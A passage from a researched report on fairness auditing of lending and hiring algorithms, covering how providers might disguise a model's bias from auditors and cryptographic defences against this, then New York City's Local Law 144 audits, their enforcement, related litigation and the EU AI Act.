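A lender also has to make money. To reach a gap of 60 points, it could approve another 240 people in group 1 with weak records, about 175 of whom would default, and refuse 240 people in group 2 with strong records, about 175 of whom would repay. Few lenders would want that model, but Verma and colleagues ignore such costs because they are looking for the worst case.

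In the paper's experiments with real types of model, the gap increased by much less than the theoretical limit. For logistic regression, a simple linear method, on the COMPAS data, the gap could hardly change once the audit covered more than about 50 defendants. The increases were also well below the limit for a small neural network tested on records of school students.

But not every model in common use is so constrained. Godinot and colleagues tried about 500 combinations of model type and settings, with audits that covered 10% of each dataset. Simple linear models left little room for the gap to vary on the two larger datasets, COMPAS and Adult. Flexible models based on decision trees let it vary by almost the full 200 points on Adult. Such models are popular for tabular data such as credit records, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a bank's model leaves little room. On a dataset of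 only 395 students, even simple models were flexible enough to cause problems.

### What private knowledge adds

All these limits apply to an auditor who has only the provider's answers to a known set of queries. An auditor with more access can do better. Goyal and colleagues found that access to a model's first hidden layers helped most in detecting answers that didn't come from the real input. If the provider won't grant such access, the auditor can use their own information.

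Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, consider an auditor who privately collects cases with known correct answers and counts how often the provider's answers are wrong. If they are wrong more often than a good model's should be, they may not come from the model that customers use.

Suppose the lender's auditor knows which applicants would repay. The lender's real decisions disagree with those outcomes for 400 of 2,000 applicants, or 20%. The policy of approving 500 people in each group would disagree with them for about 24%. The auditor can tell the two sets of decisions apart only by setting a threshold between 20% and 24%, so they need to know quite precisely how accurate an honest lender's model should be.

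Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the method offers no protection if the provider knows what the auditor will compare the answers with, so the auditor cannot rely on a public dataset. The method also fails if the correct answers show no gap between groups, because answers with no gap would then look normal.

Experiments measured how large a fairness gap could escape detection as the auditor's dataset grew from 100 cases to 5,000. For software that detects smiles in photos, the undetectable gap fell to zero. This task is easy, so all good models make nearly the same few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict threshold. For predicting employment from census data, some gap could remain hidden however many cases the auditor had. Predicting who will repay a loan is probably more like predicting employment than detecting smiles, so a lender's auditor should expect that some gap could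 remain hidden.

### Hiding the audit among other queries

An auditor can also keep the choice of queries secret. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the provider first record and fix its model's answers on a large set of cases agreed with the auditor. The auditor then looks up a random part of that set using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that prevents a database's owner from learning which entries were fetched. The auditor learns only the answers they retrieve.

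The auditor also includes a few checks, which are cases where they already know the model's real answer, for example from using the provider's public service. If *k* is the number of checks, *s* is the share of answers that are false, and *q* is the chance that the provider can't recognise a check, then

P(detecting a false answer) = 1 − (1 − *qs*)^*k*.

With 50 checks and an agreed set twice as large as the audit, the researchers calculated these chances of detecting a provider that tried to hide half its gap:

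| Data and protected attribute | Ordinary audit | Hidden audit |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, sex | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card defaults, sex | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 2% | 3% |

Each lookup takes about a thousandth of a second in a small database and under 4 seconds in an 8-gigabyte one. The provider's main computing load comes from running its model on the larger set.

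The improvement in the table is less certain than it looks, because it depends on the assumption that the provider would want to be confident of passing whichever cases the auditor drew. In all seven settings tested, such a provider had to remove the whole gap from its recorded answers instead of half. By the formula, detection depends on the share of false answers, so enlarging the set doesn't help by itself. A provider willing to risk failing would give fewer false answers, so hiding the audit would help less.

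False answers are also harder to catch when a group is small. In the hate speech data, the smaller group made up only 8% of the cases, so a few false answers could change that group's rate, and the checks would rarely include any of them. The agreed set also has to resemble the provider's real customers, or a pass is weak evidence of how the model treats them.

A single auditor can struggle to collect enough realistic cases. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) let several organisations, such as hospitals or employers, each test a language model on their own confidential cases. Each organisation shares only four counts: the number of cases from each of two groups, and the number in each group that get a favourable decision. Adding up these counts gives the same gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions as a single audit of all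 the cases. Averaging the organisations' separate gaps can be badly wrong if they serve different people.

The method assumes that the provider can't tell these queries from ordinary traffic. Some auditors may report false counts on the provider's behalf, so each auditor gives less weight to others whose reports are inconsistent with their earlier ones. In simulations, no model with a moderate or large gap passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Models close to the threshold were the hardest to judge correctly.

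### Records of live decisions

An audit that uses test cases, even well-hidden ones, doesn't prove which model made the decisions about real customers. Some newer systems examine those decisions directly, using two tools from cryptography. The first is a commitment, a code the provider publishes that reveals nothing about its model but won't match if the provider later substitutes another. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data.

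In *FairProof*, a bank commits to its model, and each customer receives a certificate with a proof that the bank computed it correctly from that model. The customer has to wait for the bank to produce the proof, but can then check it without seeing the model. On the German credit data, the proof takes up 43.5 kilobytes.

Franzese and colleagues avoid most of that wait by moving the work to a later audit:

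1. The provider commits to a model and proves that its gap on a test dataset is below a public threshold.
2. Each time the model makes a decision, the customer's software sends the auditor a code that fixes the application and the decision but reveals neither.
3. Later, the provider proves that the gap across all the recorded decisions is below the threshold. For a random sample from each group, it also proves that the decisions came from the committed model and match the customers' codes.

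If false records or a different model changed the measured gap by *ε*, and the sample includes *n* decisions from each group, the chance of discovering this is at least

1 − (1 − *ε*/2)^*n*.

Checking about 600 decisions per group gives a 95% chance of detecting a change of 1 percentage point, whether the lender has ten thousand customers or a million. This small sample is enough because the auditor draws it after the decisions are final, and any decision might be included. In the calculation by Verma and colleagues, by contrast, the provider knows which answers its model must match before it chooses the model it will use.

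In their experiments, Franzese and colleagues checked 7,600 decisions, leaving about a 5-in-a-billion chance of missing a 1-point change. For logistic regression, this took about 83 minutes on a laptop. The table compares the resources needed for neural networks, with figures for the later work averaged over a million decisions.

| System and network size | Customer's wait per decision | Other computing per decision |
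|---|---|---|
| *FairProof*, 130 parameters | 236 seconds | 80 seconds |
| *OATH*, 130 parameters | 0.23 seconds | 0.006 seconds |
| *OATH*, 42.5 million parameters (estimated) | 0.23 seconds | 9.7 seconds |

*FairProof* certifies how a model treats one person, while *OATH* certifies a gap between groups. The last row adds up to about 115 days of computing for the million decisions, which is slow but feasible for a large company. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues describe a 2025 system by Franzese and others that also certifies online fairness, meaning fairness on the data a model receives while in use.

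These proofs hold only if the customers are real, give accurate information and send their codes, and neither they nor the auditor colludes with the provider. The provider also has to cooperate, so a regulator would probably have to require it to.

A more serious obstacle for a lender in the United States is that *OATH* needs each applicant's group as an input, but for most loans the lender can't ask about race. The published method also narrows the gap between groups by giving each its own score threshold. This would expose the lender to a claim of disparate treatment, and the cryptographic proof would document that it had used separate thresholds. A legally safer version would have to keep the audit of recorded decisions, drop the separate thresholds and get the group data from another source.

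### Testing a perfect certificate

Suppose a regulator receives a certificate with none of these problems. It proves, with no error, that the hypothetical lender's model has equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates on all 2,000 applicants, and that the lender used this model for every decision.

Someone still had to choose the criterion, here equalized odds, and the tolerance. The same 2,000 decisions have an impact ratio of 0.786 and fail predictive parity, so they could not have been certified on either of those measures. This lender's gap in approvals could be certified as below 15 points but not as below 10.

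The proof also takes the recorded outcomes as given. The company behind the health-care algorithm could have committed to its model and proved that its scores were well calibrated against cost. The proof would have been correct, and Black patients would still have been sicker than White patients with the same score.

Finally, the certificate covers what the model does, not what people do with its output. If a loan officer overruled the model and refused 50 of the 440 people it approved in group 2, that group's approval rate would fall to 39% and the impact ratio to 0.70. The lender could also charge the remaining 390 a higher interest rate. The certificate would still be valid in both cases, and the regulator would have to look at the loans themselves to detect either practice.

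## What legally required audits have shown in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor compare the software's results by race and sex every year, and to publish a summary. The city has enforced the law since July 5, 2023, so there is now some evidence of how employers respond to compulsory fairness audits.

### What the law requires

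The law covers software that uses statistics or machine learning to assess job applicants and candidates for promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), it applies to early screening as well as final decisions, but not to software that searches a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply. The job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be remote but attached to one.

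The software must also "substantially" assist or replace human judgement. Under the department's rules, it does so if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a work test 30% each, needs an audit, but would not need one if it weighted all three equally.

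The auditor must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the software produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of each group that scores above the overall median. A ratio of scoring rates can hide a larger gap among the best candidates. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and their averages are a fifth of a standard deviation apart. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, so the published ratio is 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants, it interviews about 11.7% of one group and 8.3% of the other, a ratio of 0.70.

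The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose software selected people at the hypothetical lender's rates would publish a ratio of 0.786 and could keep using the software, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

Auditors normally use records of real applicants. They can pool records from several employers and different kinds of job if the employer relying on the audit contributed its own records or is using the software for the first time. If there are too few records, they can use "test data". The department's only requirement for test data is an explanation of where it came from. Auditors can't estimate people's race or sex from names and addresses.

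An auditor may also leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The rule is meant to avoid unreliable results for tiny groups, but it depends on a group's share of the data, not its size. In a dataset of 500,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 9,900 people, even though its selection rate would have a margin of error of at most 1 percentage point.

*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) compares the 2% rule with census figures for the city. American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders are all far below 2% of the population. People of two or more races make up about 3.4%, but the men and the women in that group each fall below 2%, so an auditor could leave them out of the results that combine sex and race. The paper, written for the auditing firm Eticas,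 recommends abolishing the rule.

### A search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices telling applicants about the software from 13 (3%). Most of the employers sampled hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to restaurants or warehouses.

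A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or may have an audit that it never published. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell compliance from non-compliance. When Consumer Reports emailed the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its software wasn't covered.

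The 18 employers had published 13 different reports, which contained 386 impact ratios. Nine of the ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8, the four-fifths benchmark. The paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, which doesn't quite match that count, but by either figure nearly all the published ratios met the benchmark.

### Why published audits can't represent all hiring software

Auditors describe a much less reassuring market. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law. According to Wright and colleagues, some of those who worked in auditing thought that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. These are a few people's recollections, so they can't establish how common either problem is, but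 they show how the published results could mislead.

Suppose a share *s* of all audited tools pass the four-fifths benchmark, and employers publish a share *a* of the passing audits and a share *b* of the failing ones. The share of published audits that pass is then

*sa* / [*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*].

If 96% of published audits pass, and employers are equally likely to publish passing and failing audits, then 96% of all audited tools pass. If employers are only a tenth as likely to publish a failing audit as a passing one, the true share is 71%. If they are one twenty-fourth as likely, it is 50%. More published audits would not narrow this range, because they contain no information about how much likelier employers are to publish a passing audit than a failing one.

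Employers have a financial reason to hide bad results. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in one. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. They couldn't find out why, and the employer may have stopped using the software in New York.

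### A comparison of 116 audits

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports published by early November 2024. These contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and, where the report named it, one type of job. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparing groups by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone.

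This result conflicts less with the earlier study than it seems to, because each audit contains many ratios. The 13 reports that Wright and colleagues examined had an average of 30 ratios each. If every ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of reports with 30 ratios would contain at least one below 0.8.

Many audits provided little evidence about real hiring. Auditors used test data in 16% of the reports, and some generated random scores for imaginary applicants. About half of every group will score above the median in such data, so the impact ratios will tend to be close to 1 whatever the real software does. An impact ratio should never exceed 1, because the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, but 54% of the audits contained one that did. This generally happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

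Even an audit based on real applicants may reveal little about the employer that publishes it. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from HireVue, a hiring-software company, probably included results from the same analyses. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer, and 62% of the audits didn't identify the job. The pymetrics data showed that pooled results can hide adverse impact in particular jobs.

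### When applicants' race or sex is unknown

In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Several audits had far more applicants with missing information than with known information. These people don't count towards any group's selection rate, so Gerchick and colleagues tested how much they could change the results:

1. Take one group, with *n* known applicants, of whom the software selected *k*. Let *x* be the number of applicants whose group is unknown.
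2. Assume that all *x* belong to this group. If the software selected none of them, the group's selection rate is *k*/(*n* + *x*). If it selected all of them, the rate is (*k* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).
3. Divide both rates by the highest selection rate in the audit, leaving the other groups' rates unchanged, to get the lowest and highest possible impact ratios.

Suppose an employer's software selected 560 of 1,000 applicants in group 1 and 500 of 1,000 in group 2, and there were another 200 applicants whose group is unknown.

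| Assumption about the 200 applicants | Selection rate, group 2 | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audits | 50.0% | 0.89 |
| All in group 2, none selected | 41.7% | 0.74 |
| All in group 2, all selected | 58.3% | 1.04 |
| Half in group 2, none of those selected | 45.5% | 0.81 |

In the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the assumption in the second row. The figure was 28% under the assumption in the last row, which divides the unknown applicants among groups in the same proportions as the known ones.

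Both percentages show that many reassuring ratios depend on people whom the audit left out. They are not estimates of how many tools violate the four-fifths rule. The calculation assumes the worst about whom the software selected, and both percentages include ratios that were already below 0.8.

Auditors could easily narrow the range because the software's records show whether it selected the unknown applicants. If it selected 100 of the 200 and group 1's rate stayed the same, the impact ratio in the example would be between 0.81 and 0.97. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing this information, which the law doesn't require.

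### The State Comptroller's audit and changes in 2026

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to 311, the city's help line. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. 311 told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers comply.

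The department had also reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The companies came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with published audits, so neither review could detect an employer that had published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It agreed to fix the handling of complaints and to use the city's technical experts. But it declined to look for violations beyond those that people complain about, to study why complaints are so rare, or to investigate all the potential violations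 that the Comptroller had found. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consulting firm that conducts these bias audits and would probably benefit from stricter enforcement.)

The department may now be more willing to act. In 2026 it got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official, along with more money, more staff and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools, but most of the initiatives it describes concern prices and subscriptions.

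New York's rules on hiring tools look unlikely to change soon. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, includes no changes to them. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. In Illinois, by contrast, the Human Rights Act has since January 1, 2026 prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to notify people when they use AI in those decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

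### A published audit as evidence of discrimination

A low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant show that a particular tool disadvantages a group. It would be most useful if it covered the same employer, job and period as the application and used the employer's actual cutoff. A ratio based on pooled records or on scores above the median would be weaker evidence, and one based on random test data would be worthless. Even a very low ratio would support only the first step of a disparate-impact claim.

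A high ratio is not a defence in itself, because there may still be a gap in one job or at a higher cutoff, or intentional discrimination against an individual. The law covers only race, ethnicity and sex, and it doesn't let job seekers sue an employer for failing to publish an audit.

These limits matter in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over hiring software. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023, claiming its algorithm discriminated against him on all three grounds, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). An audit under Local Law 144 would not cover age or disability. Pooled results for race might be more relevant here than in a case against one employer, because Workday supplies software to many employers. But New York's law makes employers, not suppliers, responsible for the audit.

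The court has so far decided who can bring which claims. In July 2024, it allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025, it preliminarily allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the court refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company in June 2026.

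None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated against anyone, because a judge considering a request to dismiss a claim assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers whether they would break the law. The judge also doubted Workday's argument that California's civil-rights laws don't apply, calling it "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, but this was a remark at a hearing, not a ruling. With federal agencies retreating from disparate-impact enforcement, private cases like this one will probably do more to determine what evidence companies need.

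### The European Union's approach

The EU AI Act regulates how companies build and document such software, whereas New York's law regulates what employers publish about its results. The act classes software for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness as high-risk, so it would cover the invented lender as well as an employer.

Most of the duties fall on the provider. It must use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. It must examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. It may use sensitive information such as ethnic origin to do so, under strict safeguards. Before selling the system, it must write technical documentation that includes the system's accuracy for the groups on which it is meant to be used. It must also design the system to keep records of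 its operation.

An EU regulator could therefore ask why the provider chose its data and target label, which a New York audit doesn't have to mention. But the act sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't require providers to publish selection rates by race or sex. Providers of hiring and credit systems can normally assess their own compliance without an outside auditor. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, so there are no results to compare with New York's.

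### The case for the law

Local Law 144 produced the first public statistics on how commercial hiring software treats different groups. The law's faults are well documented partly because it made employers publish audit results. For example, researchers could calculate the effect of missing data because auditors must disclose how many applicants are of unknown race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues compiled the scattered reports into a public dataset, which others can use to check their conclusions.

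The law may also have changed some employers' practices. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it no longer used such tools for jobs in New York City. The researchers think the law is most likely to help by making employers measure their tools' results and reconsider whether they need them. Whether this reduces discrimination is unknown, because the human recruiters who take over from the software may be more biased, and employers don't have to publish comparable figures for human decisions.

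Several of the proposed changes are simple. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to a public register, keep old versions available, and state which version of the tool the auditor examined. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose firm would be subject to the checks, propose that regulators rerun a small random share of audits on the actual systems to deter companies from supplying false data.
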